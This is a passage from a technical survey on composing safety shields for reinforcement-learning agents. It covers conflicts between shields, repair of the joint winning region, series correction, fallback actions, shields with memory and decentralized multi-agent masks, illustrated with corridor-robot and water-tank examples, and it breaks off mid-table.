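and then forms Xₖ₊₁ by keeping a state of Xₖ only if all the shields share an action there whose possible successors all lie in Xₖ. When a round deletes nothing, the computation stops with a final set X. Every earlier round deletes at least one state, so there are at most as many of these rounds as there are states in X₀. The repaired shield allows, in each state of X, the common actions that lead only to states in X.

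In the corridor with four units of battery, X₀ has 16 states. They are the eleven winning states outside the chargers and the five states in cell 4. The first round deletes (1, 1), where the shields have no common action. The second round deletes (1, 2), where the only common action leads to (1, 1). In the third round, (1, 3) survives because the robot can still go right to (2, 2), and from there to (3, 1) and the charger. Nothing else changes, so the computation stops with 14 states. Outside the charger, the repaired shield allows these actions:

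| Battery | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | stay, right | left, stay, right | left, stay, right |
| 3 | right | stay, right | left, stay, right |
| 2 | none (deleted) | right | stay, right |
| 1 | none (deleted) | none (doomed) | right |

The remaining states are those with battery ≥ 4 − x, where x is the cell. This is correct because the charger in cell 4 is now the only one and is 4 − x steps away. In these 14 states, the repaired shield differs from the plain intersection only in removing stay at (1, 3), left at (2, 3) and left at (2, 2), each of which leads to a deleted state.

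With most permissive shields, the final set X is exactly the joint winning region W. X contains only states in W because the repaired shield allows at least one action in every state of X, and each allowed action leads back into X. A run that starts in X and follows the shield therefore stays in X. Since X lies inside every Wᵢ, it contains no state that is unsafe for any property, so every state in X is winning for the conjunction.

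It remains to show that the computation never deletes a state of W. All of W lies in X₀, because a strategy that maintains all the properties maintains each one. Suppose all of W lies in Xₖ, and take a state in W. Some action there leads only to states in W. These successors lie in every Wᵢ, so the most permissive shield for each property allows the action. They also lie in Xₖ, so the next round keeps the state. By induction, W lies in X, and the two sets are equal. The same reasoning shows that the repaired shield allows every action that leads only to states in W, so it is the most permissive shield for the conjunction.

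In this case the repair can be done without the individual shields' lists. An action that leads only to states in Xₖ leads only to states that are in every Wᵢ, so each most permissive shield allows it. The repair amounts to solving one more safety problem, in which the only error is leaving X₀.

*Compositional Algorithms for Succinct Safety Games* (2016) applies this method to games described by a logic circuit. The algorithm splits the error condition into several smaller errors and solves one game for each, using only the parts of the state that bear on that error. If it cannot win any one of these games, it stops, because the whole game is lost. Otherwise it intersects the solutions and solves a final game on the full system, in which leaving the intersection is the error. *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)* (2016) justifies this step by the same two observations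 as the proof above. Anything outside the intersection loses one of the small games and therefore the whole game, and a strategy that stays inside wins all the small games.

The small games remove many states with little computation before the computationally demanding last game begins. Both papers also describe ways to delay that game. One method merges the solutions two at a time, solving each pair's conjunction and adding the result back to the list. Another alternates between the full game and the small ones, passing newly found losing states back to the small games until nothing changes. The order does not affect the final region, since each repaired shield is again most permissive and can go through the same procedure with the next one. It does affect the amount of computation, which in the worst case is no less than building a single shield requires.

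### More than two shields

Three shields can conflict even if every two of them are conflict-free. Put the corridor robot back at (2, 2), with both chargers open, and consider three properties. The battery must not run out, the robot must stay out of cell 1, and it must stay out of cell 3. The most permissive shields allow:

- left and right, for the battery
- stay and right, for keeping out of cell 1
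- left and stay, for keeping out of cell 3

Any two of these sets share an action, and any two of the shields can keep the robot going forever from (2, 2). For instance, the battery shield and the shield for cell 1 let the robot move back and forth between cell 2 and the charger in cell 4. But the three sets have no action in common, so the robot blocks at once under all three shields, and a designer who checks the shields only in pairs will miss this.

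Intersections also arise when there is only one requirement but the agent does not know exactly where it is. In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, each part of the environment has its own shield. If the agent could be in either the top-left or the top-right quadrant, each quadrant's shield receives the possible state in that quadrant. The agent may take only actions that both shields allow, so its action is safe in either case.

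Here too the intersection can be empty. A corridor robot with one unit of battery left may be unable to tell whether it is in cell 1 or cell 3, and it must go left from one and right from the other. The battery shield is correct for each cell, but no single action is safe in both.

### Shields that allow too little

The proof that the repair finds all of W relies on the shields being most permissive. Suppose that in some state the agent can take actions a, b and c. Action a is safe only for property 1, b only for property 2, and c for both. The most permissive shields allow {a, c} and {b, c}, which share c. But a shield that allows only {a} is also correct for property 1, and one that allows only {b} is correct for property 2. These two shields share no action, so the repair deletes the state even though c is safe.

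The corridor with cell 0 closed shows how many winning states this can remove. Suppose the battery shield instead sends the robot to the nearest charger, chooses left in cell 2, and keeps the robot in the charger once it arrives. This shield is correct for the battery property. In cell 1 it allows only left, which the keep-out shield forbids, so the first round deletes all four states there. In cell 2 it also allows only left, which now leads to deleted states, so the second round deletes three more. The computation ends with 9 states, although 14 are winning.

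The result is still safe, since the argument that X contains only winning states works for any shields. However, the composition loses solutions, and this loss looks the same as a real conflict between the requirements. A designer who sees an empty or very small region therefore cannot conclude that the requirements are incompatible unless the component shields were most permissive.

If each component's full winning region is available along with its shield, the designer can recover lost solutions by ignoring the shields' lists of actions and solving the game of staying inside the intersection of the regions. In the corridor, this recovers all 14 states. This is not possible if each component is a finished program that only outputs its preferred actions.

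### Conflict in supervisory control theory

In supervisory control theory, blocking is a property separate from safety, and shields that block each other correspond to supervisors that conflict. Designers mark the goal states, and a nonblocking system can always still reach a marked state. Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo (2024), in *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control*, trace the idea of a permissive controller to a 1987 paper on the same theory by Ramadge and Wonham. Goorden and colleagues describe a modular method that computes one supervisor per requirement, each safe, nonblocking and maximally permissive on its own. If the supervisors don't block when run together, the combination has all three properties for the whole set of requirements. If they do, an extra supervisor called a coordinator can restore those properties. Komenda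 and Masopust mention the alternative of computing the full combination and removing the part that blocks, but this produces the single huge supervisor that a modular design tries to avoid. With charger 4 as the only marked state, a coordinator for the corridor would have to disable only the three actions that the repair removed. If every state were marked, the theory would count the system as nonblocking even with a robot stuck at (1, 1), because the robot would already be in a marked state. Testing for conflict is hard in general, and Masopust (2017), in *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control*, notes that no polynomial algorithm is known.

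### Strategy templates

Every safety property has a most permissive shield, which makes the repair exact. A requirement such as "visit charger 4 again and again" generally has no such shield, for the same reason as "o is eventually true". Combining controllers for requirements of this kind therefore risks the failure with {a} and {b}. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, reduce the risk with strategy templates. A strategy template is a short set of rules that describes infinitely many winning strategies at once. The rules concern the agent's moves from one state to another, and there are three kinds:

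- The agent must never make an unsafe move.
- The agent may make a co-live move only finitely many times.
- A live group is a set of moves. If the run returns infinitely often to a state where one of them starts, the agent must make some move from the group infinitely often.

For a safety property, the template consists only of unsafe moves, which are those that leave the winning region, and it describes exactly the most permissive shield. The other two kinds of rule handle requirements about long-run behavior. The paper treats these requirements as parity conditions, in which each state has a number and a run is winning if the highest number it visits infinitely often is even.

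A template is conflict-free if every state has a move that is neither unsafe nor co-live, and if, wherever a live group has moves, at least one of them is neither unsafe nor co-live. Deleting all unsafe and co-live moves and alternating between the rest then gives a winning strategy. For safety properties alone, the first condition requires only that the shields have a common action in every state. The second condition rules out conflicts that can remain even when the shields have a common action everywhere. Suppose one template requires the corridor robot to move right from cell 3 infinitely often if it keeps returning there, and another allows that move only finitely often. The robot can always move left or stay when it is in cell 3, but it cannot satisfy both templates if it keeps returning.

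To combine several requirements, the algorithm computes a template for each, merges the rules, and restricts the game to the intersection of the winning regions. The merged template may contain conflicts even though each template is conflict-free on its own. If it does, the algorithm adds to every requirement the condition that the run visits the conflicting states only finitely often, then computes the templates again. This restricts the agent less than deleting those states would, since the agent may still pass through them. Anand and colleagues prove that the template the algorithm returns is conflict-free and that every strategy following it wins from the returned region.

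The returned region can be too small, because templates for long-run requirements do not describe every winning strategy. In the paper's example, one requirement is to visit state b only finitely often, and the other is to either visit b infinitely often or eventually loop at state a forever. The template for the second requirement describes only strategies that keep heading for b, and the first requirement makes the necessary moves co-live. The algorithm therefore finds conflicts at a and at another state, and requires the run to stop visiting both. Since eventually looping at a is the only way to satisfy both requirements, the algorithm returns an empty region, although every state is winning.

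In exchange, the method is fast. Solving a game with even two parity conditions is NP-complete. In the running-time bound of the exact algorithm, the exponent adds up over all the requirements, whereas for templates it depends only on the most complex one. Anand and colleagues compared their tool, PeSTel, with GenZiel, an exact solver. They used games from the reactive synthesis competition, rewriting some as conjunctions and adding random requirements to others:

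| Games | PeSTel, mean time | GenZiel, mean time | PeSTel faster in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 rewritten games, solved in one go | 343 ms | 64 ms | 74% |
| Over 1,400 with random requirements, solved in one go | 60 ms | 47 ms | 93% |
| The same, adding requirements one at a time | 91 ms | 208 ms | 97% |

PeSTel is faster on most games but has the higher mean time when it gets all the requirements at once. Its hard cases are games with an empty winning region, which GenZiel detects quickly. PeSTel never returned too small a region, though it reached the ten-second limit on one game in the second row and two in the third. Cases like the example with a and b therefore seem to be rare among these games. The comparison does not measure how often templates conflicted, because the algorithm repairs conflicts before it returns a result.

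A second experiment comes closer to combining safety shields. On more than 200 games, Anand and colleagues made randomly chosen moves of the agent unavailable, as if actuators had failed, and checked whether the existing template still left the agent a way around them. Forbidding a move is a safety requirement of the same type as closing cell 0. Even with 30% of the moves unavailable, most games had no conflicts, and the conflicts that occurred affected only a few states. Random failures are an easier test than real requirements, however, because a designer's requirements may well all apply to the same critical states.

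### Templates for simultaneous moves

In the 2023 games, the agent and the environment take turns. Phalakarn and colleagues extended templates to games with random moves, and *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) extended them to concurrent games, in which both sides move at once. In such games the agent may have to randomize. In the paper's example, two robots move clockwise or anticlockwise around a small grid, and one of them must get into a green cell alone. The other robot can always prevent this if the first robot's choice is predictable, but if the first robot gives both directions a positive probability, it eventually succeeds with probability 1.

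This creates a type of conflict that does not arise between safety shields. If a second template forbids the robot to go clockwise in the critical state, the robot can still go anticlockwise, but its move is then predictable, so it can no longer be sure of winning. The 2026 definition of conflict-freeness covers this case by requiring that, for each action the opponent may take, the agent has a move that counters it and that no template forbids.

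The theorem resembles the one for shields. If the combination of two winning templates is conflict-free, it is winning for both requirements together from every state in W₁ ∩ W₂, which is then the whole joint winning region. For the long-run requirements, winning means satisfying them with probability 1. For safety, the guarantee is still absolute, because the proof shows that every run that follows the safety template stays safe. The safety template is again maximally permissive.

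Anand and colleagues also measured how often conflicts occur. They used four games with 26 to 55 states, converted from turn-based games, and started with a template for one long-run requirement. Each requirement was either to visit a set of states infinitely often or to remain in it from some point on. They then added one, two or three random requirements, with sets containing 10% to 90% of the states, and drew 100 samples for each combination of number and set size. When the original requirement and a single added one were both of the "infinitely often" type, at most 36% of the samples conflicted, whatever the size of the set. Conflicts became more common with more requirements and with "remain" requirements.

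Most conflicts occurred for sets of 60% to 80% of the states. According to the paper, small sets lead to small winning regions, which leave few states where a conflict can occur, while the largest sets are easy to satisfy. A low conflict rate can therefore just mean that the winning region was small. The paper calls conflicts rare in practice, but the rate was as high as 36% with one added requirement. That rate does overstate how often requirements are truly incompatible, because these templates omit some winning strategies. None of the added requirements was a safety property. For safety properties, a conflict in some state of W₁ ∩ W₂ does prove that the joint winning region is smaller than W₁ ∩ W₂.

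## Corrections in series, fallback actions and lost memory

An intersection of shields can leave an agent without an action, but it never allows an unsafe run if every shield's list of allowed actions is correct. Many controllers instead pass one action through the shields in turn, or send a preset action when the shields have none in common. Either practice can violate a property that one of the shields enforces. The intersection can also be unsafe when a shield has to remember past actions, because the shield may compute its list from a wrong record.

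### Corrections in series

At (1, 1) with the charger in cell 0 closed, the battery shield and the keep-out shield allow no common action, so the robot violates one of the two properties in either order. If the battery shield corrects last, the robot moves left into the closed cell. If the keep-out shield corrects last, it replaces left with another action, such as stay, and the battery reaches 0 outside a charger.

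Series correction can also cause a violation where a safe action exists. Suppose both chargers are open, the robot is at (2, 2), and it must keep out of cell 1. The battery shield allows left and right, and the keep-out shield allows stay and right. Moving right is safe for both properties. Let the battery shield's fixed replacement be left and the keep-out shield's be stay:

| Order | Policy proposes | First shield outputs | Second shield outputs | Result |
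|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-out, then battery | stay | stay | left | the robot enters cell 1 |
| Battery, then keep-out | left | left | stay | (2, 1), then an empty battery |

Both shields work as designed. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, a correcting shield replaces an unsafe action with an "arbitrary but fixed" one that keeps the system in the winning region. Any such action is safe when there is only one property, but when there are two, the replacement can be safe for one and unsafe for the other. Tests can easily miss this fault, because both shields leave the action unchanged if the policy proposes "right" at (2, 2).

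The water tank example of Alshiekh and colleagues contains a similar conflict. The controller must obey the three-second rule and keep the level below 100 litres, and an open valve can add 2 litres per second while nothing flows out. Their single shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could raise the level from 94 litres to 100. A separate shield for the level alone would allow the valve to open at 97 litres, since the level can reach at most 99 after one second and the valve could then close. But if the level does reach 99, the three-second shield allows only an open valve and the level shield allows only a closed one. If the three-second shield corrects last, the tank can overflow, and if the level shield corrects last, the valve closes after one second and breaks the three-second rule.

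Series correction becomes safe if each shield chooses only from actions that the earlier shields also allow. Let shield i receive the proposed action together with the set Aᵢ₋₁ of actions that all earlier shields allow, where A₀ contains every action. It computes

Aᵢ = Aᵢ₋₁ ∩ Sᵢ(s),

passes the action on if it lies in Aᵢ, and otherwise replaces it with a member of Aᵢ. The last output then lies in the intersection of all the lists, so the safety proof for intersections applies whatever the order. At (2, 2), the battery shield passes on {left, right} and the keep-out shield reduces this to {right}. The order can still affect which of several safe actions the robot takes. If some Aᵢ is empty, the chain blocks, which the pruning described earlier prevents.

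A finished component that outputs only one action cannot pass on a list. Its designer can instead keep sending the output through the chain until no shield changes it. If the process stops, every shield allows the final action, but the process may never stop. At (2, 2), with the replacements above, the action alternates between left and stay and never becomes right.

### Checking the corrected action again

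Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, studies the same problem in controls on software agents that place purchase orders. One control replaces faulty prices, another caps the value of an order, and a third keeps spending within a budget. One simulated order had a value of 31.06, below the cap of 35.54, so it passed. The price correction then raised the value to 40.02, and nothing checked the cap again. Besanson designed the scenario so that the cap lay between the two values, and in one run 239 of 10,164 orders went through despite violating a control.

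The remedy is to make the corrections, run every control again on the corrected order, and hold the order if any control rejects it. This produced no violations in 30 simulations. The proof assumes, among other things, that the number of corrections is bounded and that no control's state changes between the last check and execution.

The result of applying several corrections can depend on their order. Suppose an agent orders 100 units at a recorded price of 5, the true price is 8, and the budget is 600. If the budget control acts first, it calculates a cost of 500 and changes nothing, and the price correction then raises the cost to 800. If the price correction comes first, the budget control cuts the order to 75 units, which cost exactly 600. Besanson found that two corrections of this kind gave different results at 86 of 243 tested combinations of quantities, prices and budgets, though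 this does not show how common the effect is in practice. The design therefore always applies the price correction first. Besanson does not claim that a fixed order is enough for three or more corrections, where a later one can make an earlier one necessary again.

Sometimes the system the shields act on determines the order in which they must run. *Verifying Policy Enforcers* (Riganelli, Micucci and colleagues, 2017) describes two enforcers for Android apps that play audio or video. When the app's screen stops, one enforcer releases the media player if the app has not done so, and the other stops playback. Each works correctly on its own, but if the release comes first, the call to stop playback fails because a released player no longer accepts it.

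Riganelli and colleagues consider run-time priorities a heuristic, since giving one enforcer precedence at each event does not guarantee that the others still work. For example, an enforcer may release the microphone when an app pauses and acquire it again when the app resumes. If a higher-priority enforcer blocks the reacquisition, the app resumes without the microphone and may fail.

Series composition is easier when enforcers only withhold events and never replace them. In *Compositional runtime enforcement revisited*, Pinisetty and colleagues study enforcers that each enforce a property by passing on the longest initial part of an event sequence that satisfies it. They prove that placing an enforcer for a safety property before one for any property that a finite automaton can check gives the same output as using a single enforcer for both.

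The reverse order can fail. Suppose a door must be closed after every opening, and a safety property allows at most three events. The input is open, close, open, close. If the door enforcer comes first, it passes all four events, and the safety enforcer then cuts the last one, which leaves the door open. If the safety enforcer comes first, the final output is open, close, which satisfies both properties. When both properties are safety properties, either order works, because shortening a safe sequence never makes it unsafe.

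### Fallback actions

In software, holding an order or withholding an event works when doing nothing is harmless. *Composing Security Policies with Polymer* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2005) uses refusal in this way in Polymer, a language for writing security policies that monitor Java programs. If two policies in a conjunction propose different replacement values for the same call, Polymer refuses the call and raises an error that the program can handle.

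A robot has no neutral option of this kind, since staying in place uses battery. At (1, 1) with cell 0 closed, defaulting to stay empties the battery one step later, and defaulting to left takes the robot into the closed cell.

The default action therefore has to be safe for every property in the state where the controller uses it. If the component shields are most permissive, no default can meet this condition at a blocked state, because an action that is safe for every property would be on every shield's list. A default can help only when the shields omit safe actions. For example, the two battery shields block at (2, 2) because they head for opposite chargers, and a default of right is safe there, while stay is not. The designer has to check the default against the winning regions, since no action is on every shield's list at a blocked state.

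The next state matters too, because an action that is safe for each property separately can lead to a blocked state, as stay does at (1, 2) with cell 0 closed. To guarantee safety from then on, the designer needs a fallback region, a set of safe states that the fallback behavior never leaves. If the composed shield allows only actions whose possible successors all lie in this region, the fallback is always available and safe.

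The choice of fallback determines how much freedom the robot keeps, and a plan of several steps can be a much better fallback than a single action. With cell 0 closed, the fallback "stay" works only from the five states in the charger at cell 4, so the robot could never leave the charger. The fallback "go right until the charger, then stay" works from all 14 states of the joint winning region, so the robot loses no freedom.

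*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) uses "stay" as the default action for agents on a grid. An agent also stays where it is when it asks to cross from one shield's region into another's and the second shield refuses. Staying is safe in that case because each shield already accounts for the possibility that a request is refused.

### Shields with memory

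A shield's list can also be wrong because the shield has recorded an action that never happened. Take the water tank again. Shield A enforces the three-second rule by counting the seconds for which it has output "open". Shield B comes after A and prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres. The valve has been closed for a long time, and the level is 94:

| Second | Level | Policy proposes | A outputs | A's count | B outputs (executed) | Seconds actually open |
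|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | open | open | 1 | closed | 0 |
| 2 | 93 | open | open | 2 | open | 1 |
| 3 | 93 | open | open | 3 | open | 2 |
| 4 | 93 | closed | closed | 0 | closed | closed too early |

In second 4, A allows the valve to close because its count has reached 3, although the valve has been open for only two seconds. Restricting B to actions that A also allows would not prevent this, because A allows both settings in second 1, including B's replacement. The violation comes from A's list in second 4, which should contain only "open".

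A wrong record can also cause blocking. If the level is still 94 in second 2, A's count requires the valve to stay open, while B forbids opening it. No action is on both lists, even though the valve is closed and could stay closed.

Both errors disappear if every shield updates its memory using the action the system executed. Each shield's record then matches the real history after every step, so its list is the one used in the safety proof. In the run above, A would record at the end of second 1 that the valve had stayed closed, and its count would remain 0.

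The usual update rules record the executed action only for a shield that works alone or comes last. In the masking design of Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield updates on the action that the agent chooses from the list. In their correcting design, it updates on its own output. If another component then changes the action, neither rule records what was executed. In the tank example, the shield cannot detect this error from its observations, which include the water level but not the valve's position.

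Polymer separates giving advice from updating memory. A policy's query method returns a suggestion and must not change anything, because a combination of policies might not follow it. A second method updates the policy's state when the suggestion is about to take effect, and a third receives the outcome, including whether the action failed. Bauer and colleagues use the third method in an email policy that logs incoming messages only if the program fetched them without an error. A shield for a valve that can jam needs the same feedback, since a command to open the valve may have no effect.

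Some shields cannot observe the executed action. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe agents that each control a valve and can measure the flow through every valve, but cannot see the other agents' settings. Water sometimes fails to flow through an open valve, so a reading of zero does not show whether the valve is closed. Each agent's shield must be able to work out its next internal state without knowing what the other agents did, so the paper's algorithm rejects some safe actions that would make that state ambiguous.

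Updating on executed actions does not protect against faulty observations. The price control in Besanson's system replaces a rejected price with the last one it accepted. A wrong but plausible price can pass the checks, be stored and reappear in later corrections. In simulations of daily ordering, wrong prices reappeared in an average of 14.7 corrections per simulation. Storing a price only after three consistent readings reduced the average to 0.2.

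### Which designs replace actions

Shields belong to the wider field of runtime enforcement, which studies components that keep a running program within its rules. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016) distinguishes enforcers by how they may intervene. Security automata stop the program when it is about to break a rule, edit automata suppress or insert events, and other enforcers hold events back until it is safe to release them. Published designs also differ in what they assume about order:

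| Design | Response to a disallowed action | Assumption about order |
|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues, masking | removes it from the agent's choices | nothing changes the action after the agent chooses |
| Alshiekh and colleagues, correction | substitutes a fixed safe action | the shield comes last |
| ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, one shield for all agents | substitutes a safe joint action that changes as few agents' actions as possible | the shield comes last |
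| ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, one shield per region | substitutes a default action | a later coordination step may overrule the shield |
| Bauer and colleagues, conjunction | follows the most restrictive suggestion | order matters only for code that policies insert |
| Bauer and colleagues, precedence | follows the first policy if the action concerns it, otherwise the second | the designer ranks the policies |
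| Pinisetty and colleagues, series | withholds events | the enforcer for the safety property comes first |

The precedence rule gives the same result as the conjunction when no action concerns both policies. Otherwise, like series correction, it can allow an action that the second policy forbids.

The shield intersections of Brorholt and colleagues and the per-agent masks of Adalat and colleagues only remove actions, so no shield can override another. Melcer and colleagues also define a shield by its set of allowed actions, but in their experiments it replaces an agent's proposed action with a safe one if the proposal is unsafe. Their algorithm gives priority to agents that come earlier in an ordering when it computes the sets. The order affects how much freedom each agent has, but the agents' choices always combine into a safe joint action.

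## Agents that act at the same time without communicating

Series correction works only if some component sees the final action before the system executes it. Agents that act at the same time without communicating have no such component. Each agent has only its own mask, and the system executes whatever combination the agents choose. The agents control different actuators, so their shields never conflict over the same control as the forklift's did. But if the requirement depends on what the agents do together, two choices that each seem harmless alone can be unsafe in combination.

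### The smallest case

Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the joint action (1, 1) is unsafe. The safe joint actions are then (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). This set is not rectangular. Each agent plays both 0 and 1 somewhere in it, so the only product that could equal it is {0, 1} × {0, 1}, which also contains (1, 1). Safe masks therefore have to leave out some safe joint actions:

| Agent 1's mask | Agent 2's mask | Possible joint actions | Result |
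|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} | {0, 1} | all four | unsafe |
| {0, 1} | {0} | (0, 0), (1, 0) | safe, maximal |
| {0} | {0, 1} | (0, 0), (0, 1) | safe, maximal |
| {0} | {0} | (0, 0) | safe, not maximal |

A safe pair of masks is maximal if adding any action to either mask would make an unsafe combination possible. This example has two maximal pairs, and neither contains the other. A single shield doesn't have this problem, because the union of all shields for a property is again a shield. The union of the two maximal pairs is the whole safe set, which no pair of masks can produce, so the agents must agree in advance which pair to use. If each agent takes the larger mask available to it, both may choose 1.

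Agents without such an agreement can allow only actions that are safe whatever the teammate does. Neither agent can then allow action 1, which leaves only (0, 0). If the agents must instead choose the same number, neither 0 nor 1 is safe against every choice of the teammate, so both masks are empty, even though agreeing to always choose 0 would be safe.

The share of safe joint actions that masks rule out depends on how tightly the requirement couples the agents. For the two robots in cells 1 and 3 of the corridor, eight of the nine joint moves are safe, and the best masks keep six of them. If ten car chargers share a supply that can power only one at a time, the eleven safe joint settings are all off or exactly one on. If two chargers were free to switch on, both could do so at once, so safe masks leave at most one charger free and keep at most two of the eleven settings. Adalat and colleagues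 note that splitting a central shield into masks generally makes it stricter for this reason, and they use promises between agents to recover lost joint actions.

### Shields built from local views

Brorholt and colleagues build one shield per agent without computing a shield for the whole system. Each agent observes only some of the state variables, and its view of a state is the list of those variables' values. The global requirement φ is the intersection of parts φ₁, …, φₙ, one per agent.

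Each agent gets a small model whose states are the agent's views. In agent i's model, action aᵢ can lead from view o to view o′ if the full system can move from some state that looks like o to one that looks like o′ when agent i plays aᵢ and the others play some combination of actions.

The part φᵢ may involve variables that agent i cannot see, so the method has to turn it into a set of safe views. Ordinary projection counts a view as safe if at least one safe state looks like it. Restricted projection counts a view as safe only if every state that looks like it is safe:

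restricted projection of φᵢ = {o : every state with view o lies in φᵢ}.

The earlier two-variable example, in which only (1, 1) is unsafe, shows why ordinary projection is unsound. Brorholt and colleagues write it as a transition system whose state is a pair of bits that starts at (0, 0). Agent i sees only bit i and can leave it at 0 with action z or set it to 1 with action p. Ordinary projection keeps view 1 for both agents, so both may choose p and reach (1, 1). Restricted projection removes view 1, so each shield allows only z. These two shields are the cautious pair of masks in the table's last row.

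The two projections agree whenever φᵢ depends only on variables that agent i can see. In that case restricted projection costs nothing.

Brorholt and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that if every agent i has a local shield for the restricted projection of its part φᵢ, and the combination of these shields exists, then the combination is a shield for φ. For the proof, suppose a run that follows all the local shields reaches a state outside φ. That state violates some φᵢ. Agent i's view of the run is a run of its small model, since the model includes every change of view that the full system can produce. A view is unsafe if at least one state that looks like it violates φᵢ, so this run ends in an unsafe view. But agent i's local shield allowed every action in the run, which contradicts the definition of a shield.

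The run has to start in a state that is winning in every agent's view. This can exclude states from which a central controller could keep the system safe. In the two-bit example, the state (0, 1) is safe, but agent 2's view of it is not.

The theorem requires that the combination exist, which is easy to satisfy because each local shield restricts a different entry of the joint action. As with disjoint controlled variables in general, the shields cannot conflict, and every allowed step leads to views that are again winning. The composed shield therefore never blocks, provided the system accepts every combination of individual actions.

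### When no local shield exists

The local shields may not exist, because each one must keep its agent safe against everything its teammates could do, including actions that the teammates' own shields would forbid.

In the platoon of Brorholt and colleagues, only the rearmost car has a local shield, because a car further forward cannot stop its follower from hitting it. Each car chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s² once per second. It sees its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them, and it must keep that distance strictly between 0 and 200 metres. This requirement depends only on what the car can see, so restricted projection loses nothing. The difficulty comes after a collision, because a car at a standstill cannot keep its distance from the car ahead, which may drive away or reverse.

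The other case study, a chemical plant, has the same problem. The plant has ten production units, each with a storage tank, and unit 9 must never run empty. Its one external supplier cannot cover the highest possible demand, so unit 9 also needs deliveries from other units. In unit 9's small model, those units may have nothing to deliver. Unit 9 therefore has no local shield unless the other units are guaranteed not to run empty.

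### Splitting a central shield

Melcer and colleagues instead start by computing a central shield, which lists the safe joint actions, and then split it into one shield per agent. They assume that all agents receive the same observation, called a label, such as the agents' relative positions. Each agent runs its own copy of the shield and tracks the shield's internal state. For the agents' shields to work without communication, the allowed joint actions must satisfy two conditions in every internal state.

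Separate masks can allow exactly the safe joint actions only if those joint actions form a Cartesian product of one action set per agent. A rule that an even number of agents must take a certain action violates this condition. With two agents, either both take it or neither does, so safe masks leave neither agent a choice about whether to take it.

They must also be unambiguous, which means that the next label is enough for every agent to work out the shield's next internal state. The valves described earlier can violate this condition because a flow reading of zero does not show that a valve is closed. Suppose agent 1's valve has to keep each new setting for three seconds, so the shield must record when the valve opened. If agent 1 may either open its valve or leave it closed, agent 2 cannot work out the next internal state from a zero reading.

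Most central shields satisfy the conditions in some states and violate them in others. The algorithm of Melcer and colleagues therefore looks for a part of the safe set that satisfies both, separately for each internal state and label:

1. Pick any safe joint action and give each agent a mask that contains only its own entry.
2. Take the agents in turn, and for each agent try every action that is not yet in its mask. List the joint actions that adding this action would make possible.
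3. Add the action if all the joint actions on the list are safe and none causes ambiguity. Otherwise reject it.

In the smallest case, with (0, 0) as the starting choice and agent 1 going first, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

| Candidate | New joint actions | Decision | Masks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (start) | (0, 0) | keep | {0} and {0} |
| action 1 for agent 1 | (1, 0) | add | {0, 1} and {0} |
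| action 1 for agent 2 | (0, 1), (1, 1) | reject | {0, 1} and {0} |

The result is one of the two maximal pairs. If agent 2 goes first, or if the starting choice is (0, 1), the algorithm returns the other pair. Melcer and colleagues say the favored agent has the "right of way". The other agent must accommodate anything the favored agent may do, but it always has a safe action.

One pass over the candidates is enough because masks only grow, so a candidate rejected for making an unsafe joint action possible would still do so later. The result is therefore maximal, but it may be far from the largest possible. Suppose each agent can choose 0, 1 or 2, and a joint action is safe if both agents choose 0 or neither does, which gives five safe joint actions. Starting from (0, 0), the algorithm can add nothing and keeps only that joint action, whereas starting from (1, 1) it keeps the other four.

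In the valve example, the ambiguity test makes the algorithm restrict agent 1 to one setting in that state, even though both settings are safe. Agents lose actions here because they cannot tell afterwards what happened, rather than because they cannot coordinate beforehand, as in the smallest case.

### The safety theorem and its assumption

Melcer and colleagues prove that the individual shields together enforce the central shield and never block. The masks start with one safe joint action, and the algorithm adds an action only if every new combination is safe, so the product of the masks contains only safe joint actions. The product is never empty because it contains the starting joint action. Ambiguity checks ensure that all agents compute the same next internal state, so the argument applies again in the next step.

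The theorem assumes that the system accepts every joint action in every state. Melcer and colleagues give a counterexample without this assumption. Two states have the same label, and chance determines which comes next. One accepts only the joint action (a₀, a₁), and the other accepts only (a₁, a₀). A central shield can allow both joint actions because the system excludes whichever one the current state doesn't accept. If the agents' masks allow both, they also allow (a₀, a₀) and (a₁, a₁), which the central shield forbids. If the masks allow only one, the agents have no acceptable joint action when the other state occurs.

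If the central shield is Cartesian and unambiguous everywhere, the individual shields together allow the same behavior as the central shield and are maximally permissive. Each set of safe joint actions is then a product A₁ × … × Aₙ, and every action in Aᵢ passes both tests, so the algorithm ends with exactly the sets A₁, …, Aₙ. A central shield without memory is always unambiguous, so it only has to be Cartesian for this result to hold. For other central shields, Melcer and colleagues guarantee only that the individual shields are at least as permissive as fixing one safe joint action per state.

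The algorithm finds individual shields whenever a central shield exists and the theorem's assumption holds, while the method based on local views often finds none. However, the algorithm needs the central shield as input, and designers turned to component shields to avoid computing one. For two agents on a grid, the central shield had 71,130 states before Melcer and colleagues removed duplicates and unreachable states. Computing it took about five minutes, and splitting it into individual shields took less than thirty seconds.

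### How much freedom the split costs

Melcer and colleagues tested the split on four grid maps where two agents must swap places without colliding, and on a task where two particles with momentum must not collide or drift more than ten units apart. Each agent has five actions, giving 25 joint actions. On the grids, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 joint actions per shield state, and the individual shields together allowed 22.07. For the particles, the averages were 21.67 and 20.81. These small losses fit the observation that a central shield is usually Cartesian when the agents are not competing for the same space. Because the averages cover all shield states, they give little information about the contested states, where the agents lose most of the freedom.

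The agents then learned the tasks with a central shield, with individual shields or with no shield. The table shows a selection of the average scores, with the number of safety violations per 100 test episodes in brackets:

| Task | Central shield | Individual shields | No shield |
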